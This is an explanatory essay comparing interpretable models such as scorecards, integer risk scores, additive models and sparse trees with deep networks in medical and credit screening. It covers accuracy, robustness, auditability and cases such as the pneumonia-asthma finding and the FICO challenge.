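# Interpretable models and deep neural networks in medical and financial screening: accuracy, robustness and auditability

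## What is the choice between a simple and a deep screening model?

Screening means sorting many people by estimated risk to decide who gets a closer examination, a referral or a refusal. Hospitals screen for disease and lenders for default, and both now use statistical models for much of the sorting. These models turn facts about a person into a score, and they range from a points table that fits on a sheet of paper to a deep neural network with millions of adjustable numbers. The choice between them affects how many people the institution misjudges, how reliable the model is on unusual inputs, and whether outsiders can check it.

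German banks often ask for a score from SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit bureau, when someone applies for a loan. In March 2026, SCHUFA introduced a score that applicants can work out themselves, as Fiedler reported in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (2026). The new score is an example of a simple screening model. It awards points on twelve criteria, for a total between 100 and 999. According to the law firm PwC Legal, an applicant with no defaults, collection proceedings or insolvency filings gets 264 points for that alone, and the older method used about 250 data points.

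Screening photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, is at the other end of the range. Diabetes can damage the retina's small blood vessels and cause blindness, so clinics photograph diabetic patients' eyes to look for early signs. A deep neural network can check the photographs for these signs. It passes the pixel values through many layers of simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the labels that specialists gave to a large set of earlier photographs. The trained weights are a complete record of the calculation, but a doctor could not learn anything about the patient by reading them.

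Screening models also differ in their inputs. A credit file is tabular data, which means it is arranged in rows and columns. Each column, such as late payments or the age of the oldest account, is meaningful by itself, unlike a single pixel in a medical image.

### Thresholds and false alarms

Both models output a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which to act on it. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags at a given threshold, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms.

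Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people, of whom 1% are ill, with a model that has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 people the model flags, 90 are ill, which is about 15%. In general form:

P(ill | flagged) = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

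With these numbers, the share of flagged people who are ill is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or 0.15. The model is good by ordinary standards, but most of its alarms are false because healthy people outnumber ill ones by 99 to 1. If 10% of the people were ill, two in three of those flagged by the same model would be ill.

Real hospitals see similar figures. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems that use software from Epic Systems to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When the threshold at each site was set so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the flagged visits involved sepsis. That threshold was 14 out of 100 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a threshold that suits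 one hospital can be badly wrong for another.

Two further measures describe a model's scores. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is the match between predicted and actual frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives each person in a group a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 of them turn out to be cases. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, halving every risk predicted by a well-calibrated model leaves the AUC unchanged because the ranking stays the same, but a lender who prices loans from the halved risks will lose money.

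Since most flagged people in the example are healthy, someone has to be able to question a flag. In eye screening, a second examination largely serves this purpose. Lending has no equivalent check, because a bank that wrongly refuses an applicant never finds out that the person would have repaid. The error goes undetected unless the applicant can contest the score. Whoever reviews a flag also needs more information than a "high risk" label, which they can only follow or ignore.

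*To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in Copenhagen that listened to emergency calls and alerted the dispatcher when it detected a cardiac arrest, which occurs in fewer than 1% of calls. On recorded calls, the system found more arrests than the dispatchers did, and found them sooner. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise a significantly higher share of cardiac arrests than dispatchers who did not, and they rarely acted adequately on the alerts. Amann and colleagues suspect that the dispatchers didn't trust the system, because it raised many false alarms and didn't show which words in the call had triggered an alert. This is plausible, but the trial did not compare alerts that gave reasons with alerts that did not.

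### Readable, explained and secret models

Discussions of "transparent AI" often conflate three different arrangements. One is the interpretable model, whose structure lets a person follow how the inputs produce the output. The new SCHUFA score is an example, because its points table is the entire model.

Unlike an interpretable model, a black-box model with a post-hoc explanation relies on a separate method, applied after training, to explain its output. One such method fits a small readable model that imitates the large one. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the black box on every input, it could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%, and the reader cannot tell which cases those are. Even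 an imitation that matched every output could misdescribe the model, because it may use different features. Rudin's example is a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the US data, so an imitation that used race could predict the model's outputs fairly well and still give a false account of how the model reached them.

Outsiders cannot inspect even a simple model if its owner keeps it secret. The first version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2018, was a penalised logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of patient measurements into a probability and is trained with a penalty that keeps the weights small. A statistician could have read it in an afternoon if Epic had published it. Rudin makes the same point about COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict re-arrest. Its documentation suggests that people could understand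 the model if the vendor disclosed it.

"Black box" therefore covers both models that are secret and models that are too complex to understand. Publishing a deep network would end the secrecy but do little to explain it, because people can download its weights and still not understand how it works. A secret model can also be simple, as Epic's old regression was. Epic's second version, built from boosted trees (many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it), reached AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 in the study by Wong and colleagues, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the regression at the same sites. The gain can't all be credited to complexity, since Epic also corrected earlier faults in its method and the hospitals tuned the new model on their own records.

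### What an outsider can check

Auditability is how far an outsider can check what a model does, why it gave an output and whether it meets a stated rule. An auditor can examine four things, and access to one does not bring access to the others:

- the inputs: which facts the model uses, and whether they are correct for this person;
- the logic: how the model combines them;
- a single output: why this person got this score;
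- performance: how often the model is right across many people, and for which groups it is wrong.

The German score does well on the first three. SCHUFA lets people view their stored data free of charge and recalculate the score from it. Applicants cannot measure the score's performance themselves, because that takes the repayment histories of many borrowers. SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* reports that about 25% of companies have moved from its older industry scores to the new one, with about half of all customers expected by the end of 2026. An applicant who recalculates the new score may therefore still face a lender that uses an old one.

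A published formula does not end all complaints. The German consumer federation vzbv (2026) collected reports from people whose rating had dropped from "very good" to "good", "acceptable" or lower although their finances had not changed. One of them told the Bavarian consumer advice centre that the new rating was neither transparent nor justified. The formula can show such a person which criteria lost them points, but whether those criteria deserve those points depends on the model's performance and fairness.

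Epic's first sepsis model is the opposite case, because its logic is closed but anyone with patient records can measure its performance. Epic had reported an AUC interval of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled results from independent researchers who tested the model in their own hospitals, and found an AUC of 0.65 across the records of more than 900,000 patients. The researchers didn't need the formula to discover this gap, but it would have helped them find out why the gap existed.

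### Three ways an input can go wrong

A model that performs well on clean test data may do worse when its inputs change. Any change to an input is called a perturbation, and three kinds matter for screening.

Some changes to a model's input are deliberate. A loan applicant may move debts around before applying, and an attacker may alter the pixels of a scan by amounts too small to see. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose to change the model's output. Companies cite this sort of gaming as a reason to keep their models secret. Rudin replies that gaming poses little risk to a well-designed score, because if the only way to raise a credit score is to become more creditworthy, the lender should welcome the attempt.

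Accidental noise covers typing errors, blurred photographs and faulty laboratory values. Long questionnaires are especially exposed. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors, and Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, over half of all questionnaires will contain at least one mistake. (For 130 independent entries the figure is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%.)

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For example, a network trained on images from a hospital's old X-ray machines can lose accuracy when the hospital buys new ones, even if every image is clear and nobody has tampered with it. In credit scoring, SCHUFA says one reason for replacing its previous scores is that they dated from 2016, and that consumers have since taken out more very small loans and made more use of comparison websites.

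### The dispute over accuracy

The choice between a simple and a deep model would be easy if both predicted equally well. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) is the classic argument that they do not. It compares single decision trees, which a person can follow branch by branch, with random forests, in which a hundred or so randomly varied trees vote on the answer. On a breast-cancer data set, the single tree misclassified 5.9% of test cases and the forest 2.9%. Breiman graded trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and forests F for interpretability and A+ for prediction. He called this conflict the Occam dilemma and advised aiming for accuracy first, then trying to understand the model. But the forest's advantage was not always so large. On a diabetes data set, few clinics would notice the difference between the tree's error rate of 25.3% and the forest's 24.2%.

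Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, where logistic regression and short rule lists often perform about as well as neural networks once the data are properly prepared. Three rules about age, sex and past offences matched COMPAS on data from one Florida county. Rudin adds that interpretable models help their makers find faults in the data and improve the next version. She therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box where an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

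Rudin argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) that the conflict between accuracy and simplicity should often vanish when outcomes are noisy. The argument starts from Breiman's observation that many quite different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. The Rashomon set is the collection of all models in a class whose error is close to the lowest achievable. Noisy outcomes make this set large because they cause complex models to do worse on new data, which pushes the modeller towards a simpler class, where a larger share of models perform about equally well. Since simple functions can also approximate many complicated ones, a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. The argument requires both noise and approximation, and it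 doesn't guarantee that such a model exists for any particular data set.

Rudin accepts, however, that very complex networks perform best when the input determines the answer, as when a photograph either contains a chair or does not. The two opening cases seem to differ in this respect. Whether a borrower defaults depends on future illnesses and job losses that no credit file contains, whereas a specialist's grade of a retinal photograph depends mostly on what is in the photograph, even if specialists sometimes disagree.

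Breiman and Rudin disagree partly about which models count as simple. Breiman meant linear models and trees grown one split at a time by a 1984 algorithm. Rudin includes additive models, which sum a separate curve for each feature, and trees that modern computers optimise as a whole. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, told Breiman in 2001 that a scorecard of this richer kind had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same data. Breiman replied that this was an exception, but Rudin thinks such results are typical. How much accuracy lenders and hospitals lose by using simple models has to be measured.

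Another answer, from medicine, is that a good explanation is poor evidence that something works, whoever is right in that dispute. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still cannot fully explain why lithium steadies mood. Surgeons had a clear rationale for radical mastectomy, that removing more tissue would prevent recurrence, but clinical trials showed it to be false. On this view, hospitals should test a model on patients like their own and use it only for the task they tested, and choosing a readable model that misses more disease would harm patients for the sake of reassurance. Amann and colleagues list a similar objection to explainability, that clinicians may care more about validated performance than about how a system reached its output. They add that a clinician who can see which features a model uses may mistake a correlation for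 a cause.

The argument is strong against treating readability as a substitute for testing. It is a weaker case for choosing the most accurate model, because patients benefit only from what people do with a model's output, and in Copenhagen the more sensitive system made no measurable difference to the dispatchers' detection rate. The argument is also largely compatible with Rudin's proposals. Someone who cares only about tested performance gives up nothing by accepting a readable model that performs equally well, and has little reason to object to publishing the comparison. The disagreement is limited to tasks where readable models still perform worse after a serious attempt to close the gap, and it is about how many additional missed cases or bad loans to accept for the sake of readability.

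## How does an interpretable model work, and how is it checked?

Most readable models for tabular data are scorecards, risk scores with small whole-number points, additive models or short decision trees. They differ in how many steps a reader has to follow and in how the software sets the numbers.

### Scorecards

A credit scorecard usually starts as a logistic regression, the type of model behind Epic's first sepsis tool. The regression works with odds. If 50 borrowers repay for each one who defaults, the odds of repayment are 50 to 1. Taking the natural logarithm of the odds lets each fact about an applicant add a fixed amount to a total or subtract one from it:

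ln(odds) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The x's are the facts, and the b's are weights that training adjusts to fit past outcomes. Developers normally divide each feature into ranges and give each range its own weight. They choose the ranges using the weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of a ratio. The ratio is the share of all good borrowers who fall in a range divided by the share of all bad borrowers who do. MathWorks' *case study for a credit scorecard analysis* recommends choosing ranges so that the weight of evidence only rises or only falls from one range to the next, because the points then do the same. Otherwise, a card could deduct more points for two late payments than for three, which would be hard to defend.

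Weights such as 0.35 are awkward to add by hand, so lenders convert them to points:

score = offset + factor × ln(odds)

factor = points to double the odds / ln 2

The lender chooses how many points double the odds and which score corresponds to a given reference odds. In an example from the documentation of Toad, a software package for building scorecards, each additional 20 points doubles the odds, and a score of 600 corresponds to odds of 50 to 1. The factor is 20 / 0.693 = 28.85, and the offset is 600 − 28.85 × ln 50 = 487.1. A score of 620 corresponds to odds of 100 to 1, and 580 to odds of 25 to 1.

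Here is an invented applicant on an invented card that uses this scale.

| Feature | Applicant | Weight | Points | Best possible | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value (b₀ and offset) | | 1.00 | 516 | 516 | 0 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 80% | 0.00 | 0 | 26 | 26 |
| Late payments in two years | one | 0.40 | 12 | 35 | 23 |
| Age of oldest account | 6 years | 0.35 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
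| Credit applications in six months | one | 0.25 | 7 | 14 | 7 |
| Total | | 2.00 | 545 | 611 | 66 |

Log-odds of 2.0 are odds of repayment of about 7.4 to 1, or a 12% risk of default. Banks set their own cut-off scores according to how much risk they will accept, as the FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007) notes. If this bank's cut-off is 560, it refuses her. Her heavy credit use and her late payment account for 49 of the 66 missing points. If she used less than 30% of her limit, she would score 571 and pass. Anyone with the table and her file can check these calculations by hand.

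Even here, which feature lost her the most points depends on the comparison. The table compares her with the best possible applicant. If the average applicant gets 10 points for credit use and 30 for late payments, then compared with that person she loses 18 points for late payments and only 10 for credit use, so the order reverses. A lender that gives reasons from a scorecard has to choose a comparison and should disclose it.

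A model that produces an ordinary credit score is not necessarily simple. *Cubic Ridge Regression for Scaling Machine Learning Credit Risk Scores* (Sinay, Jiang and Jennings, 2025) uses the same formula to put a boosted-tree model's output on an ordinary credit-score scale, where a score of 650 was meant to represent odds of about 4.7 to 1. With the usual straight-line conversion of the model's output to log-odds, borrowers scoring around 650 had odds of 6.6 to 1. A curved conversion brought this to 4.3 to 1. The points on a card can therefore add up correctly and still misstate the risk, an error that can be detected only by checking scores against repayment records.

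### Risk scores with small whole numbers

Some medical scores are short enough to memorise. CHADS₂ estimates the risk of stroke from five yes-or-no questions. Heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over each add one point, and an earlier stroke or mini-stroke adds two. An 80-year-old with diabetes and none of the other conditions scores two points, which means a risk of 4.0%. The maximum score of six means a risk of 18.2%.

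A panel of experts chose the questions and points in CHADS₂. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, present a method called RiskSLIM that chooses both from data. It searches for whole-number points, for instance between −5 and 5, that make this sum as small as possible:

average of ln(1 + e^(−y × s)) + C₀ × (number of features used)

Here s is a person's total score, and y is +1 for a case and −1 for a non-case. The first part, the logistic loss, is largest for confident mistakes. A case with a score of 3 adds 0.05 to the loss, while a case with a score of −3, which corresponds to a predicted risk of 5%, adds 3.05. The second part adds C₀ for every feature in the model, so a feature stays in only if it lowers the logistic loss by more than C₀. Users can also set their own rules, such as allowing at most five features, or requiring the model to include high blood pressure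 if it includes sex.

A simpler method than RiskSLIM is to run an ordinary logistic regression and round the weights. Ustun and Rudin tried this on six data sets, with a limit of five features. Simple rounding turns every weight below 0.5 into zero, and on one data set, about telephone marketing, it removed every feature, so the model gave everyone the same score. A common remedy is to enlarge the weights before rounding so that the biggest becomes 5, but this makes the predictions far too extreme. On 961 breast-cancer records, the enlarged and rounded score had an AUC of 0.846, about the same as RiskSLIM's 0.843, but its predicted risks differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 16.2 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for RiskSLIM. Ustun and Rudin acknowledge that their rounded scores lack the expert adjustments that developers make in practice, so real scores may be better.

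The search is difficult because even 14 candidate features, with at most five in use, allow over 200 million ways to assign points from −5 to 5. RiskSLIM avoids trying them all by tracking the value of the best score found so far and a lower bound that no permitted score can beat. When the two are equal, the score found is provably the best possible on the training data. RiskSLIM reached that point within 20 minutes on two of the six data sets, including the breast-cancer records. On the hardest, a collection of emails, a gap of 28% remained between the two values.

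If a five-question score performs badly, the developer can blame the limit of five questions. The proof that no better five-question score exists lets an auditor confirm that the limit is the cause and ask how much a sixth question would help.

### Additive models

An additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

ln(odds) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

To score a patient, a reader finds the patient's age on the age graph, notes the height of the curve, does the same for every other feature and adds the heights. The graphs describe the computation exactly, as *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022) points out, whereas a post-hoc explanation approximates it. A scorecard is also an additive model, but its curves are coarse steps based on ranges that someone chose. Newer methods usually use steps too, according to *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025), but they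 can use many more and find the edges from the data.

The explainable boosting machine builds its curves from small decision trees. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, describe the training, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The algorithm starts with the same prediction for everyone and computes each person's residual, the difference between the actual outcome and the predicted probability.
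2. It fits a small tree to the residuals using one feature only, say age, and adds a fraction of the tree's output to the age curve.
3. It updates the residuals and moves to the next feature, until every feature has had a turn.
4. It repeats the cycle until the error on a separate set of records stops falling.

The finished model may contain thousands of trees, but all the trees that use age add up to a single curve for age. Ordinary boosted trees can't be read this way because one tree can mix several features. The algorithm also repeats training on random resamples of the data and averages the results. Where the resampled curves differ more, the graph has wider error bars.

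Some effects depend on two features together. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) found one in records of pneumonia patients. Among patients without cancer, the risk of death rose with age, but among those with cancer it was highest for the youngest. A model that only adds a fixed amount for cancer to an age curve cannot produce this pattern. After fitting the single-feature curves, the algorithm therefore ranks all possible pairs by how much of the remaining error they explain, and adds the best few. The pneumonia data had 46 features, which gave 1,035 possible pairs, and the model used ten of those pairs. Each pair appears as a coloured grid, which is harder to read than a curve.

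### Optimal sparse trees

A decision tree uses a series of questions to sort each person into a leaf, an end point with a prediction attached. The standard method, which produced the single trees in Breiman's comparison, chooses the most useful question at each step without revising earlier choices.

This can go wrong when features matter only in combination. Suppose that patients do well on either of two drugs, but badly on both or neither. In a balanced group, asking about one drug alone doesn't separate the patients who do well from those who do badly, so the standard method may ignore both drugs and split on something irrelevant. An optimal sparse tree comes from comparing whole trees, using the sum

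share of people misclassified + λ × (number of leaves)

With λ set to 0.01, an extra leaf is worth having only if it corrects more than 1% of all predictions. The penalty also speeds up the search. If the best tree so far misclassifies 12% of people with four leaves, its total is 0.16. Any tree with 16 leaves has a total of at least 0.16 even if it makes no mistakes, so the computer can discard every tree of that size or larger without examining it.

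Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, tested GOSDT, a program of this kind that finds provably optimal trees. It requires yes-or-no features, so someone must first turn age or income into questions such as "over 60?", and the resulting tree is proven optimal only among trees that use those questions. The researchers found that GOSDT's performance depended heavily on how rare the positive cases were.

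The formula may explain this. If 1% of people are ill, a single leaf that labels everyone healthy has a total of 0.02, made up of 0.01 for errors and 0.01 for the leaf. A two-leaf tree that identified every ill person without a false alarm would also total 0.02, so the search could return either. In screening, where true cases are usually rare, developers need a smaller penalty per leaf or a greater weight on missed cases.

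### The pneumonia and asthma case

The best-known example of what a readable model can reveal comes from a US project in the mid-1990s. The project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one of the project's data sets, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

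Another team member's method learned simple if-then rules. It was less accurate, but people could read its output. According to one rule, a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. In an AAAS conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalls that the researchers took the rule to the project's doctors, who said it was probably a true pattern in the data. The doctors considered asthma so dangerous in pneumonia patients that those with asthma usually went straight into hospital, often into intensive care. In his 2017 slides, *Transparent ML*, Caruana adds that people with asthma tend to seek help sooner. The early and intensive treatment worked so well that patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients.

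The rule summarized the records correctly, but it was dangerous to use for admission decisions. The records showed how often asthmatic patients died after intensive treatment, whereas the hospital needed to know how often they would die if it sent them home. Following a model that rated them as low risk would have meant withholding the treatment that had kept them alive.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had picked up the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix it, such as removing asthma from the inputs or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried that the networks had learned other patterns they didn't know about. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually intensive care, a network might rate them as low risk too. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but asthma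 had one visible weight in that model, which they could change by hand.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on one of the old data sets, which had 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. The same pattern reappeared. Asthma is a yes-or-no feature, so its "curve" has only two values, and the value for patients with asthma was below zero, which means lower predicted risk. They describe how a developer can repair the model by deleting the term or by asking an expert to redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Neither repair changes the other curves. *GAM Changer* (2021) presents a graphical tool for making such edits.

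The graphs also showed two suspicious patterns that the original project had missed: chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, faster and more intensive care, but hadn't confirmed it. The heart-rate graph was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the data contained no values in that range. Whoever compiled the records had apparently treated those rates as normal and entered them as zero.

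This case is relevant to the argument that hospitals should rely on tested performance and not worry about how a model works. Testing the 1990s networks on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the danger, because asthmatic patients in the test set had received intensive care too. Predicting a low risk for them would have improved the test result. Caruana (2022) says in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the same model suits a health insurer, who wants to predict outcomes under usual care, but needs repair before it guides treatment. A clinical trial might have exposed the problem, but only after the hospital had sent some asthmatic patients home.

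The asthma effect is also easy to find in a neural network by entering the same patient twice, with and without asthma, and comparing the outputs. This works for any effect someone thinks to check, but the graphs show all the effects at once, including those nobody suspected. Judging whether an effect is wrong still takes medical knowledge, which was needed to accept the finding that cancer raised the risk and reject the finding that asthma lowered it.

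Deleting the asthma term may not remove all of the treatment effect, because wheezing and chronic lung disease were separate features in the same data and both are common in people with asthma. Redrawing the term requires an estimate of the risk asthmatic patients would face without intensive care, which these records can hardly provide. The new value is therefore a medical judgement and needs its own justification.

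### Limits of reading a model

When two features carry overlapping information, their weights are partly arbitrary. If two features always have the same value, weights of 1 and 0 give exactly the same scores as weights of 0.5 and 0.5, or 3 and −2. Real features overlap less, but the training method still influences how the weight is divided between them.

Chang and colleagues showed this with two versions of the explainable boosting machine on the Florida re-arrest data. The standard version, which trains on each feature in turn, learned a clear effect of race. A "greedy" version, which always trains next on the most useful feature, learned almost no effect of race, although its overall error was within 0.5% of the standard version's. Chang and colleagues argue that the greedy version had attributed the effect to other features correlated with race. An auditor who looked only at its race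 graph could wrongly conclude that race made no difference to the scores.

They also report that the greedy version did worse for some minorities. Its loss was about 6% higher for the 31 Asian defendants but lower for the 11 Native American defendants. These groups are small, and the evidence from a larger data set on income is stronger. There, the greedy version's loss was 5% higher overall and 19% higher for the 271 people in the smallest racial category.

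Different kinds of additive model disagree even more. On the re-arrest data, three models had AUCs between 0.742 and 0.745, but the length of a defendant's stay in jail had no effect on predicted risk in one and raised it steeply in another. This is Breiman's Rashomon effect again: a simple model's curves are only one of several accounts that fit the data. Each graph still accurately describes its own model, so an auditor can use it to establish how the lender's model treats an applicant, but not what makes people default.

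Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based additive models, partly because they can represent sudden jumps. In intensive-care records, the trees found a sharp drop in risk at one exact value of a measure of oxygen uptake, 332. That was the average value, which someone had filled in for patients without a measurement, most of them healthier than the rest. The tree-based models also showed dips in risk at blood pressures near 175, 200 and 225, perhaps because doctors treat patients more intensively above those thresholds. But when Chang and colleagues generated artificial outcomes from a smooth blood-pressure curve, the trees still produced a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. A jump in a graph is a reason to investigate the data, and may turn out to come from the method. (Caruana, who helped develop the explainable boosting machine, is also an author of this comparison. On recovering known curves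 in the worst case, it scored below two of its rivals.)

Length is a more practical limit. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model with 3,956 features and 4,456 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. An auditor who spent one minute on each term's graph would need about 74 hours. Caruana and colleagues instead list, for each patient, the terms that add most to the risk. For one patient with a 93% predicted risk, the top six terms were all drugs, mostly for cancer and its side effects, and together they multiplied the odds of readmission by about 4.7. Such a list is a good way to check one prediction but a poor way to find a mistake like the asthma term, which lowers the predicted risk and so would never appear at the top.

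Short models can be hard to read too. *Shape Arithmetic Expressions* (2024) questions the common assumption that people can understand any plotted curve, since some methods produce very jagged ones. Large trees are also hard to read. Billa and colleagues limited ordinary trees to a depth of six questions because deeper ones typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes. Interpretability therefore depends on a model's size as well as its type.

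Finally, being able to read a model's rules does not show that they are causal. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing features and retraining would change some of the remaining graphs, which could not happen if each graph measured a fixed causal effect. Similarly, the scorecard in the example gives 26 points for low credit use because people with low use have usually repaid. If the applicant borrows from a relative to pay down her credit card, she gains the points and passes the cut-off, but she owes as much as before.

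## How much accuracy is lost on credit files and patient records?

A good additive model is usually nearly as accurate as the best black box on credit files, patient records and other tabular data, and sometimes just as accurate. Plain logistic regression can fall much further behind, as it did in the pneumonia project. The measured loss of accuracy therefore depends on which interpretable model the researchers chose and how much work they put into it. It also depends on the outcome being predicted, because no model can predict events from records that contain no information about them.

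### The FICO credit challenge

In 2018, the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac (FICO) published about 10,000 anonymised applications for credit secured on the applicants' homes. Each application had 23 features from credit-bureau files. FICO challenged researchers to predict which borrowers would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, and to explain the predictions.

FICO asked for explanations but did not require a readable model. A team mostly from Duke University, including Rudin, entered one anyway. In *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) explain that each of the 23 features is meaningful on its own. Rudin expects readable models to be about as accurate as more complex ones on data of this kind.

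Their model sorts the features into ten groups, such as late payments and length of credit history. A small scorecard for each group produces a probability of default, and a final formula weights and combines the ten probabilities into one. The team also fixed the direction of some effects in advance, so a longer credit history, for example, can never raise the predicted risk.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, compared this model with common black boxes. They divided the data into ten parts and used each part in turn as the test set. They ran the black boxes twice, once on the original features and once with each number replaced by the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, such as "is the average account less than 48 months old?"

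| Model | Accuracy, original features | Accuracy, prepared features | AUC, prepared features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable, two layers | | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Readable, one layer | | 73.6% | 0.805 |
| Logistic regression | 69.9% | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 70.9% | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Neural network, two layers | 68.4% | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| Neural network, eight layers | 67.4% | 72.2% | 0.792 |
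| Random forest | 67.9% | 69.7% | 0.757 |

The readable model beat XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, by 0.6 percentage points, but results varied by about two points between test sets. I would call that a tie, and making the neural network deeper did not produce a clear winner.

Preparing the features affected accuracy far more than the choice of model did. It raised the accuracy of logistic regression by 3.2 points and that of the two-layer network by 4.7. Part of the gain may come from how missing values were handled. FICO coded them as −7, −8 and −9, and using these codes as ordinary numbers makes "no record" equivalent to a very low value. The prepared data instead have a separate yes-or-no feature for each code.

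This result may not generalise. About half of these borrowers fell seriously behind, because FICO's data came from people already selected as risky, and a model that does well on them may do less well on ordinary applicants. The team also ran its rivals' models itself, and the random forest did worse than even logistic regression, which may mean that the black boxes were not tuned enough. According to FICO, the winning team scored highest on a test of how useful its explanations were to a data scientist who could not see the model's prediction, so accuracy did not decide the contest. The Duke team received a separate recognition award.

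FICO's *Combining Machine Learning with Credit Risk Scorecards* also describes a case in which a readable model was less accurate. The company built an ensemble of trees that outperformed its scorecard, and concluded that the scorecard was losing "a significant amount of predictive power". It considered the ensemble impractical because nobody could tell a borrower the reason for a score, but used it as a target while redesigning the scorecard to narrow the gap. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but the procedure is sensible, because a lender can use a black box to estimate how much predictive power its scorecard is losing without using the black box to score applicants.

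### Comparisons across many data sets

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular data sets. After 68,500 runs, they concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability. Billa and colleagues, discussing these results, add that a black-box model performed best on 14 of the 20 data sets, although the best additive models did nearly as well.

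These two statements are compatible. If black boxes and interpretable models were equally likely to be more accurate on each data set, the black boxes would come out ahead on 14 or more about 6% of the time, so they probably do have a slight edge. "No strict trade-off" means that this edge is not universal and is often small.

Sofie Goethals of the University of Antwerp and researchers at the business school INSEAD used a stricter definition of a readable model. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* puts the limit at about seven rules or nodes, which would exclude most additive models. The researchers tested nearly 100 benchmark data sets, from areas including bankruptcy prediction and medical diagnosis. In almost 70% of cases, a more explainable model could replace the black box without loss of accuracy. In the remaining 30% or so, the more explainable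 model was less accurate. A bank or hospital can't be sure beforehand which group its data belong to, so it has to train both kinds of model and compare them. The researchers advise companies to do this and to keep the simple model if the difference is insignificant.

The result of such a comparison depends heavily on which readable model it uses. Billa and colleagues tested seven readable methods on 79 data sets with yes-or-no outcomes. They included no black box, so their results rank readable models only against each other. The explainable boosting machine came first by a clear margin, and naive Bayes, a method that treats all features as independent, came last. Logistic regression, decision trees and the rest fell in between, and their order varied by data set. A researcher who uses logistic regression or a single tree to represent all readable models will therefore tend to overstate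 how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable model.

Accuracy also depends on a model's settings. Billa and colleagues cite an earlier test in which the developers of IGANN, a rival additive model built from neural networks, found that it could beat the explainable boosting machine. Billa and colleagues attribute the different result to the earlier test's settings, which prevented the boosting machine from using pairs of features.

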